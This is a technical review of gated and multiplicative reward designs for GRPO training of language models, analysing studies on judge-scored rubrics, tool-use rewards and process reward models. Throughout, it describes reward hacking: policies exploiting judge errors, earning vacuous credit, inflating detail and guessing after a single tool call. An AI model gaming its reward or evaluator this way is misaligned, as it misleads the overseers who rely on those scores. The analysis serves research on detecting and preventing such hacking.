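*When the Judge Should Not Decide* (2026) reports that training with a gated reward did not improve accuracy on new questions over ordinary GRPO. The test was weak because it sampled only two responses at a time. With two responses, GRPO ignores the size of the difference between their rewards, so a gate could affect training only by reversing their order or creating a tie.

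### Judge scores as multipliers

A judge's score can also scale the reward without ever reducing it to zero. In *ADAGUARD*, Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues (2026) train a model to decide whether a user's message violates a company's policies. They multiply the correctness reward by a judge's score for the quality of the reasoning. They train with GDPO, which standardises each score separately, so adding the quality score as another component would have given it as much influence as correctness.

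The correctness reward ranges from −1.25 to 1.5, so a plain product would again give worse reasoning a higher reward whenever the verdict was wrong. The main results compare the finished model with other safety filters, so they don't isolate the multiplier's effect.

A multiplier has no effect unless it varies between responses to the same prompt. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) proves this for a reward that combines a quality score with whether a plan succeeds when another model executes it. In practice, general-purpose judges often give nearly uniform marks. *CreativeGame* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-class models tended to give 7 out of 10 whatever they were grading. *Correct Is Not Enough* instead trains a reward model to tell similar responses apart, using good and deliberately damaged versions of the same solution.

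When the primary score itself comes from a reward model, a smooth multiplier may work better than a threshold. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) compares two ways to discourage long responses. Let Q be the quality score and L a length factor that is 1 or less and falls as the response grows. The product is

Q × L = Q + Q(L − 1),

while the gated version adds the whole penalty, L − 1, only if Q reaches a threshold. For a checker that returns 0 or 1, the two are identical. In training on a learned reward, the product matched ordinary GRPO on quality while shortening responses. The gated versions scored lower, and their responses became too short.

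The study's explanation is instability caused by the hard threshold. The formulas suggest a more specific problem, which is that a long response earns more with a quality just below the threshold than just above it. With a threshold of 0.5 and L = 0.5, a response with a quality of 0.49 earns 0.49, but one with a quality of 0.51 earns only 0.01 because the penalty now applies. The product gives 0.245 and 0.255, so it has no such drop.

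Ma and colleagues use fixed discounts instead. Their system has several language-model agents write and revise browser games. It records the reward in a memory that guides later versions, rather than using it to train a policy. The reward adds scores for new game mechanics, a judge's rating of creativity and other qualities, and subtracts up to 0.25 in penalties. The system multiplies the total by 0.25 if a playability score is below 0.6, and by 0.5 if the game fails a test of whether it runs.

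Under these discounts, a high score on one criterion can make up for failing another. An inventive game that doesn't run can drop from 0.8 to 0.4 and still beat a plain working game with 0.3. Negative totals are also a problem here, since failing to run would raise a game's score from −0.2 to −0.1.

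## When the gate can be fooled or leaves something out

With a gate in place, training can raise the reward only by getting more responses through the gate, whether they deserve to pass or pass by mistake. If a reliable program decides what passes, training mostly pushes the model to solve the task, but if a learned critic decides, training partly pushes the model to find the critic's errors.

### What a false pass earns

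To illustrate with hypothetical numbers, suppose the Trust-Anchored Gating reward of Li and colleagues has a gating weight of 1. A response that passes the gate then earns 1 with the auxiliary score and 0.5 without it.

Suppose a low-effort response is wrong but always gets the full auxiliary score. If the judge wrongly passes it with probability f, its average reward is f. An honest attempt succeeds with probability 0.3 but misses the auxiliary score, which halves its reward, so it averages 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. The low-effort response has the higher average reward when f exceeds 0.15.

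The gate still helps, because under a plain sum the low-effort response would earn 1 + f against the honest attempt's 0.3 and win even with a perfect judge. But the gate protects least on hard tasks. If an honest attempt succeeds with probability p, it falls behind once f exceeds p/(1 + λ), where λ is the gating weight. With λ = 1, that threshold is 0.45 for an attempt that succeeds 90% of the time and 0.025 for one that succeeds 5% of the time.

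The gating weight also matters more than it did with an answer checker. If p is 0.3, raising λ from 0.25 to 4 lowers the threshold from 0.24 to 0.06, because a larger weight makes a false pass more valuable relative to an honest success.

These figures are for a judge that never passes a failed honest attempt. If the judge passes those at the same rate f, the honest attempt earns 0.5 × (0.3 + 0.7f), and the threshold rises to about 0.23. A judge that is lenient towards all wrong answers therefore does less harm than one that is lenient only towards one kind of response that the policy can learn to produce.

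A judge's average accuracy does not reveal that second kind of leniency. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) reports runs in which policies exploited the more accurate of two judges more often. It also shows that developers can predict which of a judge's errors a policy will exploit first from how often the policy already produces outputs that could trigger each error and how often the judge then errs.

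### Training against a weak judge and a strong one

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud et al., May 2026) follows such errors through training. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, on about 19,800 science prompts. In each subject, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the judge and another used the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, with all other settings the same. The reward was the weighted share of criteria that the judge credited, with no gate. The runs therefore show how a policy finds a judge's errors, but not how much a gate would worsen the damage.

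Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues examined the criteria that the judge had newly begun to credit. They calculated the share of these, by weight, that all three frontier models on a panel rejected, and called it the *exploitation rate*.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

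By the end of the runs with the weak judge, most of the policy's apparent new successes were false passes. The reward kept rising while the panel's scores levelled off. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained on the medical prompts with the same judge, showed a similar rise of about 25 percentage points.

Results on HealthBench, an outside test, were consistent with the panel's. The medical policy trained with the weak judge improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 at step 350 and stayed close to that score.

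The panel can also be wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the models' verdicts with those of medical and science experts, using macro-F1, which gives passes and fails equal weight. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3. The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, scored about 80, and the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. Since the strong judge matched the experts about as well as the panel members did, the panel may have been wrong to reject some of the credits that judge gave during training. The weak judge was only four to six points behind the strong one, but training against it went much worse.

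### Errors on compound criteria

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 incorrect credits from the four runs. GPT-5.4 described what each verdict had failed to enforce, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions.

| Error | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Crediting a compound criterion that the response only partly meets | 36.0% |
| Treating implied content as if the response had stated it | 34.6% |
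| Accepting the right topic or a related idea in place of the exact claim | 29.4% |

The most common type, at 32.9% of all cases, was a criterion that requires both A and B when the response supplies only one. This happened even though the judges' instructions were to credit a criterion only if the response met every part of it, except for lists of examples.

GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many incorrect credits as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. A stronger judge seems to make the same kinds of mistakes less often.

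Partial satisfaction is a particular problem for joint criteria. ProRubric has the judge give one verdict on a description that combines many conditions, and these judges erred most often on criteria of that form. A developer could instead have the judge give a separate verdict on each condition and use a program to multiply them. A response that lacks one condition would then pass only if the judge wrongly credited that condition.

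This would also make the gate stricter with good responses. If the judge wrongly rejects 4% of satisfied conditions, independently of one another, a response that meets all eight conditions in a group passes only 72% of the time (0.96⁸). Neither study compares the two designs directly.

### Vacuous statements and inflated detail

Judges sometimes mark a criterion as met when the response contains nothing the criterion requires. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) calls this *vacuous credit*. In its example, a patient asks how often to have checkups after a stent procedure and whether the schedule varies by region. One criterion requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model says only that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marks the criterion as met.

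Fan and Yoon tested how far credit depends on content by having GPT-5.5 edit 1,000 responses that had earned credit during training. In one version, it deleted everything needed to satisfy the criterion and kept the generic statements, and in the other it did the reverse. The table shows how often the judge still credited the criterion.

| Judge | Required content deleted | Generic statements deleted |
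|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

For GPT-4o-mini, deleting the substance lowered the rate by only 11 points more than deleting filler. The test depends on GPT-5.5 having removed everything relevant. It also started from responses the judge had already credited, so the rates for empty answers in general may be lower.

A gate that depended on such a verdict would protect little against reward hacking. In the earlier calculation, an honest attempt that always succeeds but misses the auxiliary score earns 0.5, while an empty response that passes 70% of the time and meets the auxiliary score earns 0.7.

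Even without a gate, one false award can reverse the direction of an update. Suppose three responses earn 0.5 and a fourth earns 0.6, of which 0.2 is vacuous credit. The fourth is the only response with a positive advantage, but without that credit it would earn 0.4 and be the only one with a negative advantage. When Fan and Yoon trained Qwen3-8B on HealthBench conversations with either judge, the training reward rose while the scores from three stronger judges on a separate test set fell.

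Part of the remedy is a small gate inside each criterion. The judge scores whether the response satisfies the criterion, whether it contains the required content and whether the evidence supports it, and the lowest of the three becomes the criterion's score. Removing both these checks and a cap for unsupported claims elsewhere in the response lowered the score by 1.2 points on HealthBench-Hard and 2.6 on a benchmark of dental X-rays. Preventing the rubric's wording and weights from changing during training lowered it more, by 3.2 and 4.4 points. Each configuration had a single run, so the smaller differences could be noise. The same judge also gives all three scores, so taking the lowest doesn't remove an error that affects all of them.

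Detail can also mislead a judge. Mo, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built *AGENTIDEABENCH*, a benchmark in which models rate research ideas for originality, feasibility, clarity, impact and specificity. While calibrating it, they found that ideas scored higher on clarity and specificity when they included named entities and precise restatements of known mechanisms, which benefited strong models. They call this *detail-density gaming*. It appeared even though nobody was training a policy on the scores.

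Multiplying sub-scores compounds such a bias when it raises more than one of them. If extra detail raises both clarity and specificity from 0.5 to 0.6, their product rises by 44%, enough to offset a fall of about 30% in originality.

Mo and colleagues redefined clarity and specificity as precision about the idea's new contribution, and capped the originality and specificity scores of text that was incoherent or read like a template. An early version of the judge had rated a set of landmark papers below the average model. The revised judge was tested on a different set, seven award-winning papers rewritten as hypotheses, and gave them an average of 7.7 out of 10, above the best model's 6.3. The revision also made the judge compare each idea with retrieved literature, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the new definitions.

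### What no criterion mentions

Two responses with the same sub-scores earn the same reward under a sum, a product, a minimum or any gate. A gate can make a neglected criterion decisive, but it cannot account for a quality that no criterion measures. If a policy can raise a measured score by giving up some of that quality, training favours doing so. This is a practical case of the theorem by Skalse and colleagues that nearly every proxy is hackable. ProRubric's failure clauses cover more faults, but only those that their writer anticipated.

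Mahmoud and colleagues examined this problem separately from judge error, using the medical policy trained with the strong judge. The panel preferred this policy's answers to the untrained model's on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% when it did not. The panel also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without the rubric, and these ratings show where the answers had become worse.

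| Quality | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely reason is that the rubrics mostly rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of presentation. In a sample of 12,956 criteria, these presence criteria carried 90.2% of the weight. Criteria for the absence of faults carried only 8.6%, including 3.6% for factual correctness. During training, the share of presence criteria satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria satisfied fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters and contained more false claims.

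These are correlations, since Mahmoud and colleagues did not retrain with a different rubric. The stronger judge reduced the damage. In medicine, GPT-5.4's ratings of overall quality fell by 0.95 points with the strong judge and 2.26 with the weak one. In science, they fell by 0.31 with the strong judge and 1.65 with the weak one. Some of the loss with the weak judge must have come from its errors. But even the science policy trained with the strong judge won only 37.6% of comparisons against its untrained version when GPT-5.4 judged without a rubric.

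A gate might help with factual correctness, which had criteria but little weight. If those criteria multiplied the rest of the reward, a false claim would lower the reward far more, provided the judge could recognise it. This change would not help with conciseness in a rubric that doesn't mention length.

Naming more faults probably helps. Physicians wrote the HealthBench rubrics, which give 22.5% of their weight to the absence of faults. On HealthBench prompts, judges with and without the rubric chose the same answer in 58.5% of comparisons where neither declared a tie, compared with only 27.8% for the rubrics from the training data. The prompts also differed, so the rubrics may not explain the whole gap.

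### Gating on the wrong score

A gate can also fail when the scores are accurate, if the developer makes the wrong one the condition for the rest. The table gives the average rewards in the earlier two-action model with a compatibility of 0.1, a success rate of 0.9 and a gating weight of 1. The sum is halved to put it on the same scale.

| Reward | Auxiliary action | Primary action |
|---|---|---|
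| Sum | 0.55 | 0.505 |
| Gate on the primary score | 0.10 | 0.505 |
| Gate on the auxiliary score | 0.55 | 0.10 |

The summed reward slightly favours the auxiliary action, and gating on the auxiliary score increases that advantage to more than five to one. A long, correct answer then gets no reward, however heavily the gated score weights correctness, so the reward gives no incentive to preserve the ability to produce one.

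The rewards under Trust-Anchored Gating are then the same as in Theorem 2 with the two actions swapped, so the guarantee is reversed, and GRPO's average update drives the policy to the auxiliary action from any starting point. This happens even if the primary action always solves the task. In that case, a policy trained on the sum would have settled on whichever action was more probable at the start.

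Developers are more likely to gate on a learned score that looks like the task itself, such as rubric coverage scored by a judge that credits empty statements, than to gate correctness on brevity. Li and colleagues' method of choosing the score that changes the policy least would not reliably prevent this mistake. It detects only shortcuts that are rare before training, and many of the untrained model's responses may already contain the generic statements that earn credit.

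A program checked correctness in all of Li and colleagues' experiments, so they did not test the choice between several learned critics. They also leave open what to do when a task has several primary scores, or none that deserves priority.

### Stronger judges and larger panels

The runs with GPT-OSS-120B are good evidence that a stronger judge reduces exploitation, but the judge has to stay accurate on the responses the policy learns to produce. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue from theoretical analysis that over-optimisation depends mainly on errors among the highest-scoring responses, where a reward has to separate excellent responses from merely great ones. Testing a judge on the untrained model's responses may therefore miss the errors that matter later in training.

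Adding judges helps if they make different mistakes. Suppose each of three judges wrongly passes a low-effort response 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three pass it 0.8% of the time, far below the 15% threshold in the first calculation. If they always err together, the rate stays at 20%.

The evidence suggests that evaluators share many errors. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model on the GSM8K word problems, using models' evaluations as the reward. When the policy evaluated itself, accuracy improved at first but later fell while the reward kept rising. An ensemble of evaluators made the reward smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training.

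Mahmoud and colleagues also found that, in medicine, requiring three frontier models to agree brought the verdicts no closer to those of human experts. The panel's unanimous verdicts had a macro-F1 of 80.5, and its members scored between 79.7 and 80.9 individually.

### Gates decided by a program

Confident prose or extra detail cannot persuade a program, and gating has worked best with answer checkers and unit tests. Verma also reports that the hacking stopped once he made his search agent's other rewards depend on a score computed by a program, although his later runs suggest that the gate was not the only cause.

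Many open-ended tasks have parts that a program can check, and Yu and colleagues use programs for those. For the remaining criteria, they show a judge only the context it needs, so that irrelevant material cannot serve as a shortcut.

Fan and Yoon add a check that depends less on a judge's opinion. A small model, Qwen3-1.7B, answers multiple-choice questions about the case using only the policy's response, and its correct answers count toward the reward. They keep only questions that this model gets wrong without the response, so generic advice should earn little reward. Every version in their ablations kept this check, so its separate effect is unknown.

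Programs can also pass bad work, such as the incorrect software patches that satisfied their unit tests. The programs' errors are easier to repair, since a developer can add a test for a known failure. But a program gate, like a rubric, misses any quality it does not check.

### Criteria that the policy does not train on

Criteria that never affect a policy's reward can reveal a decline that the reward does not show, because the policy cannot learn to satisfy them. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the physicians' criteria revealed such a decline while the rubric score was still rising.

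In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) instead leave a random part of the rubric out of the reward at each training step. They use the same selection for every response to a prompt so that the scores remain comparable. Because no single criterion counts at every step, a shortcut that satisfies only one criterion becomes less dependable.

They used GPT-4o-mini as the judge in training and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge that costs about 20 times as much, for evaluation. The table gives the stronger judge's average scores between steps 400 and 600, on HealthBench-Hard for medicine and ResearchQA for science.

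| Policy and subject | Full rubric | About 30% hidden | About 50% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Hiding criteria raised the score in all but one comparison, but it only slowed the decline. In science, the 8-billion-parameter policy fell 21.5 points from its peak with the full rubric and 16.4 points with half of it hidden. Yang and colleagues improved results further by hiding similar criteria together. If three criteria repeat one requirement and each is independently hidden half the time, all three are hidden only 12.5% of the time, and the policy still earns reward for that requirement the rest of the time.

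Stopping earlier would have helped more. With the full rubric, the same science policy had peaked at 67.5, ten points above the best late average in the table. A developer needs a signal other than the training reward to find that peak.

A stronger judge can supply it, and Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal that needs no judge. They show the policy the rubric, sample its responses, and measure how much less probable those responses become when the rubric is removed. This drop in probability shrinks while the policy is learning to meet the rubric without seeing it. In all four of their main runs, the drop was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. The signal uses the rubric as its standard, so it cannot detect faults that the rubric omits.

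Rubric dropout, which hides criteria at random, is risky if it can hide the gating criterion. Li and colleagues tried it in their experiment with correctness, brevity and negative answers, and the policy learned both shortcuts and lost much of its accuracy. On a step that hides correctness, only the shortcuts earn reward. A developer who combines rubric dropout with a gate would therefore have to apply the gating criterion at every step and hide only the criteria it gates.

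## When the gate stays shut and nothing is learned

A gate can also fail by letting nothing through. If no response in a group passes, all the rewards are equal, every advantage is zero, and the reward contributes no gradient. The policy then learns neither a shortcut nor the task from that prompt. It may even get worse. Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) point out in *VeriGate* that a KL penalty still acts on such groups, so the only remaining update pulls the policy back towards the original model.

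### How rarely several criteria pass together

Suppose each response passes the gate with probability p, independently of the others. All G responses in a group then get the same verdict with probability

p^G + (1 − p)^G.

If the gate requires a single criterion that half the responses meet, the chance that a group of eight contains no success is under 1%. If it requires five independent criteria, each met by half the responses, only 3% of responses meet all five (0.5⁵), and only about 22% of groups of eight contain a success. A developer would need groups of 73 responses for a 90% chance of at least one. The pass rate is higher if responses that meet one criterion tend to meet the others. If the same half of the responses met all five, it would be 50%.

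Judge errors add to the problem. A judge that is right 95% of the time on each of ten criteria, with independent errors, passes a perfect answer only 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). In the example with five criteria, such a judge would leave the overall pass rate at 3%, because it would wrongly credit as many criteria as it wrongly rejected. But only 77% of the responses that passed would meet all five. Most of the responses that passed would be the only pass in their group, so GRPO would give them an advantage of 2.65 whether or not they met all the criteria.

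The danger therefore comes mainly from requiring many conditions at once. A prerequisite gate on one answer checker, such as c(1 + s), gives no signal when every answer is wrong, but neither does a reward for correctness alone. When every answer is correct, the gated reward can still rank them by the auxiliary score s.

On hard problems, though, even a single checker often rejects every response in the group. Agrawal and colleagues measured the share of prompts on which two Qwen2.5-Instruct models earned no reward, before and after one pass of GRPO through the training data.

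| Model | Problem set | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | MATH | 45.6% | 39.9% |
| 1.5 billion parameters | DAPO-MATH | 82.9% | 78.2% |
| 7 billion parameters | MATH | 41.7% | 39.3% |
| 7 billion parameters | DAPO-MATH | 79.2% | 77.5% |

### A gate on a task the model cannot yet do

In one of Verma's early runs, the reward stayed at zero for 156 steps because it was pass-or-fail and the model never solved the task. This is known as the *cold start* problem. Verma warns that a correctness gate can recreate it, because the model has nothing to learn from if no response passes the gate. His search agent avoided the problem because the F1 score gave partly correct answers some reward, which kept the gate at least partly open for many responses.

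A run can still be working even when many groups give no signal. When Verma trained a 32-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, about 70% of the steps showed zero reward, and he drafted an order to stop the run. But the average reward on the other steps was 0.48, and the model was learning steadily. He recommends logging the share of groups with identical rewards, and counting all-wrong and all-correct groups separately, because all-wrong groups call for easier problems and all-correct groups for harder ones.

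For a real cold start, he suggests doing supervised fine-tuning first, giving partial credit, or starting with easier tasks. He doesn't test these against one another, but other studies offer some evidence.

*Drive by Hindsight and Foresight* (Chen, Jia and Zhong, 2026) trained a model to answer questions about traffic scenes using software tools such as object detectors and distance estimators. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions was 37.8% before training, 67.1% after supervised fine-tuning, 64.5% after GRPO alone, and 79.1% after fine-tuning followed by GRPO. Fine-tuning first clearly helped, but the model also improved with GRPO alone.

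Starting with easier tasks differs from dropping the hard ones. In *LongRLVR*, Chen, Shieh and Bing (2026) trained models to answer questions about long documents. Qwen2.5-7B scored 38.6 on the LongBench v2 benchmark with only easy questions removed from the training data, and 35.8 with hard ones removed. Their reward gave partial credit, which may be why the hard questions were useful.

Another option is to discard groups with identical rewards and sample more prompts, as the GRPO variant DAPO does. This fills each batch with informative groups, but the policy still learns nothing directly from problems it never solves. In Agrawal and colleagues' tests of the smaller model on six mathematics benchmarks, DAPO averaged 24.6% and ordinary GRPO 24.8%.

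### Leaving the gate slightly open

The models in *LongRLVR* first list passages as relevant and then answer. The paper proves that, when only the answer earns reward, the training signal for choosing one necessary passage shrinks as the policy becomes less likely to choose the others that make it useful. If an answer needs five passages, and the policy picks each one independently half the time, the signal for any one of them is a sixteenth of what it would be if the policy always picked the other four.

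The remedy is a reward for the list itself. Let c be the answer's reward and F the accuracy of the list, an F-score that counts missed passages more heavily than irrelevant ones. The total is

R = c + ηF + (1 − η)cF.

With η = 0 this is the prerequisite gate c(1 + F), and with η = 1 it is the plain sum c + F. The researchers chose η = 0.1, so a wrong answer with a perfect list earns 0.1, and a fully correct answer earns 1 with a useless list or 2 with a perfect one.

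In tests with two models, LongBench v2 scores were highest at η = 0.1 and lower with either the closed gate or the plain sum. At η = 0.1, Qwen2.5-7B scored 38.6, compared with 32.4 when only the answer earned reward. Rewarding only the list raised scores quickly at first, but they later fell. These results are the most direct evidence for leaving a gate partly open, although they come from one benchmark.

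GRPO probably helps here, because when every answer in a group is wrong, only the term 0.1F varies, and standardisation gives it the same influence as a full-weight score. Once some answers are correct, the answer reward dominates. The same mechanism makes a small weight on brevity dangerous, because it can reward short guesses that replace the work of answering, whereas finding the right passages is part of that work.

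Even so, a policy that can't tell which passages matter could get some easy credit by listing them all. If 4 of 64 were relevant, F would be 0.25.

### Paying for tool use on wrong answers

The driving agent's reward leaves a wider opening.

| Answer | With a valid tool call | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.5, or 0.7 if the reasoning cites the agent's memory | 0 |
| Wrong | 0.2 | 0 |

Chen and colleagues give two reasons for giving a reward of 0.2 for wrong answers. A fully gated reward gives no signal on questions the model can't yet answer, which are the ones where tools should help most. And after fine-tuning, the model could already answer many questions directly, so they worried that rewarding correct answers reached without tools would make it stop using tools.

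A wrong answer with a tool call earns more reward than a correct one without. The paper argues that the policy cannot exploit this, because seven calls earn no more than one and a correct answer with a tool call earns more than twice as much as a wrong one. It also says that once a group contains a correct answer, the wrong answers with tool calls get negative advantages.

This last claim is not always true. Suppose four responses are correct without a tool and four are wrong with one. The mean reward is 0.1, so the correct answers get an advantage of −1 and the wrong ones +1. The claim can fail even when the correct answer used a tool. If one response earns 0.5, one earns 0.2 and six earn nothing, the response that earned 0.2, a wrong answer with a tool call, gets an advantage of +0.67. The claim holds when every response uses a tool, because the wrong ones then share the lowest reward.

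The easy strategy is to make one valid tool call, ignore the result and guess. Open-ended questions are even more vulnerable because the correctness test handles only multiple choice and marks every open-ended answer wrong, so only a tool call earns reward on them.

The loophole didn't prevent learning, since multiple-choice accuracy rose by 12 points in this stage. But the reported ablations compare training stages, not reward designs, so they don't show whether the extra 0.2 helped.

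### Credit for prerequisite steps

*SCOPE-RL* delays its correctness-gated reward until the second stage of training, because on hard problems the gate would return zero for nearly every response. The first stage gives credit for intermediate results that a program can check. Before training, the researchers generate a chain of sub-questions for each problem. The policy sees the sub-questions but not their answers.

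If fewer than half of eight attempts solve the original problem, the policy tries again with the sub-questions included. Let Πᵢ be 1 if the first i sub-answers are all correct and 0 otherwise, and let c be 1 if the final answer is correct. With m sub-questions, the reward is

R = ½ × (Π₁ + … + Π_m)/m + ½ × Π_m × c.

With four sub-questions, a response that gets only the first two right earns 0.25. One that gets all four right but the final answer wrong earns 0.5, and a completely correct response earns 1. A group can therefore have useful differences in reward even when no response gets the final answer right. Credit stops at the first mistake, so the policy can't earn more by guessing later sub-answers.

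The table shows the average accuracy of Qwen3-8B on four mathematics and science benchmarks. The GRPO runs had the same total training budget as the two stages together.

| Training data | GRPO on correctness | After the first stage | After both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO-Math | 55.8% | 65.9% | 66.4% |
| Big-Math | 53.6% | 62.4% | 64.8% |

Most of the gain in accuracy came from the first stage. Some of it may have come from the sub-questions themselves, which show the policy how to divide up a problem, rather than from the credit for answering them.

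This design also allows easy credit, since half the reward is available without the final answer. A response that answers all four sub-questions correctly but gets the problem wrong earns 0.5, while one that solves the problem but misses the last sub-question earns 0.375. If the first sub-answer is wrong, the reward is zero, even if everything after it is right. The risk is smaller than with a judge, because the policy has to produce correct sub-answers and can't earn credit with confident prose. The second stage also returns to the original problems and gives no reward for a wrong final answer.

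### A learned critic only when the checker gives no signal

*VeriGate* uses a *process reward model*, a learned critic that scores each step of a solution. Training uses correctness alone when a group contains both correct and wrong answers, and uses the step scores when every answer is wrong. The credit for a step is its own score plus the scores of all later steps, standardised over every step in the group.

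The experiments also include versions that use the process reward model on every prompt. These are the average accuracies of the 1.5-billion-parameter model on the six benchmarks.

| Training signal | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Correctness only (GRPO) | 24.8% |
| Product of step scores, on every prompt | 10.0% |
| Product of step scores, only if all answers are wrong | 26.7% |
| Separate credit for each step, on every prompt | 21.7% |
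| Separate credit for each step, only if all answers are wrong (*VeriGate*) | 27.8% |

Restricting the learned critic to all-wrong groups made a large difference, however the step scores were used. The gain over ordinary GRPO was smaller, at 3.0 percentage points for this model and 1.6 for the 7-billion-parameter one. The paper's headline figures of about 20% and 12% are averages of relative improvements. About two thirds of the smaller model's gain came from one benchmark, AMC. Dr. GRPO reached 26.6% without a process reward model.

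When every solution in a group is wrong, the policy can still learn to write steps that the critic scores highly, and Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that the critic's biases can affect those updates. The critic is also likely to be least reliable on these prompts. Its scores separated correct from wrong solutions reasonably well on MATH-500 but much less well on the harder DAPO-MATH problems.

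Shifting or scaling the summed credits of every step in a group by the same amount provably leaves the advantages unchanged. This rules out one kind of exploit, but not a trick that only some responses use. Summing may also favour long solutions. Four good steps scoring 0.9 each give the first step a credit of 3.6, while ten mediocre steps scoring 0.5 each give it 5.

*VeriGate*'s policy exploited the critic less than a policy trained on the product of the critic's scores. In one comparison, both policies were correct less than 2% of the time. The policy trained on the product scored 0.51 with the critic used in training but only 0.03 with a different one, while *VeriGate*'s policy scored 0.20 and 0.14. On a set of especially hard problems, however, correctness stayed close to zero under *VeriGate* as well, so better-looking steps did not soon lead to correct answers.

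### Factors that no longer separate responses

A factor can also stop working because every response passes it. In *Correct Is Not Enough*, where a second, fixed model carries out the policy's plans, let q be the chance of success with the plan, q₀ the chance without it, and m the plan's quality score. The average reward is

R = 0.5q + 0.5m(q − q₀).

If m has the same value k for every plan in the group, this becomes

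R = 0.5(1 + k)q − 0.5kq₀.

Since q₀ is the same for every plan for a given problem, GRPO cancels both the multiplier and the shift, and the quality score has no effect.

This came close to happening when the researchers used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the judge, which gave the maximum score to 573 of 600 plans. Average accuracy on programming benchmarks was 51.5%, compared with 52.3% when only success earned reward and 54.9% with a reward model trained to tell similar plans apart.

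The paper extends the result to judges whose scores are nearly constant, but the extension doesn't always hold under GRPO. Suppose eight plans are equally helpful, and the judge gives seven of them 1.0 and one 0.9. The plans then differ only in their quality scores, and the one with 0.9 gets an advantage of −2.65. A nearly saturated judge has little influence when success varies within the group, but when success is constant, the update depends on small differences in the judge's scores that may be arbitrary.

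If the reward were only m(q − q₀), a useful plan that the reward model wrongly scored at or near zero would earn little or nothing. The separate term 0.5q keeps at least half of the incentive to help the second model. Removing this term lowered average accuracy from 54.9% to 52.7%.

### Hard thresholds and smooth gates

When the primary score allows partial credit, a hard threshold can leave the policy with nothing to learn from a group of responses, where a smooth gate would not. If correctness ranges from 0.1 to 0.45 and the gate requires 0.5, every response gets zero reward, although some are much closer than others. One solution is to reward the primary score outside the gate, as Verma does with F1. A closed gate then removes only the auxiliary reward, and the policy can still learn from differences in F1.

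A hard threshold also makes the reward jump abruptly at the cutoff. Suppose four responses have perfect style and differ only in correctness. The table compares their rewards when the style score is multiplied by a hard gate at 0.5 and by the earlier smooth gate, 1/(1 + e^(−10(c − 0.5))).

| Correctness | Hard gate | Advantage | Smooth gate | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | −1 | 0.02 | −1.41 |
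| 0.49 | 0 | −1 | 0.48 | −0.08 |
| 0.51 | 1 | +1 | 0.52 | +0.07 |
| 0.95 | 1 | +1 | 0.99 | +1.42 |

The hard gate treats the response at 0.49 the same as the one at 0.10, and the response at 0.51 the same as the one at 0.95. If a judge mistakenly scores the 0.49 response at 0.51, its advantage jumps from −1 to +0.58. Under the smooth gate, the same error barely changes its advantage.

The smooth gate has its own weakness, because this formula never reaches zero. It is still about 0.007 when correctness is 0, and GRPO can enlarge even that in a group of worthless answers, as it does with a plain product. Verma's factor, F1 × σ(F1), avoids this because it is zero when F1 is zero.

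The best setting may also change as the policy improves. For agents that use websites, Verma recommends a graded gate while success is rare and a hard one once the agent sometimes succeeds. Until then, he would reward progress only when a program confirms that something has changed, such as a form now containing the correct values. Rewarding the click alone would let the agent keep earning reward by filling in fields without ever submitting the form.
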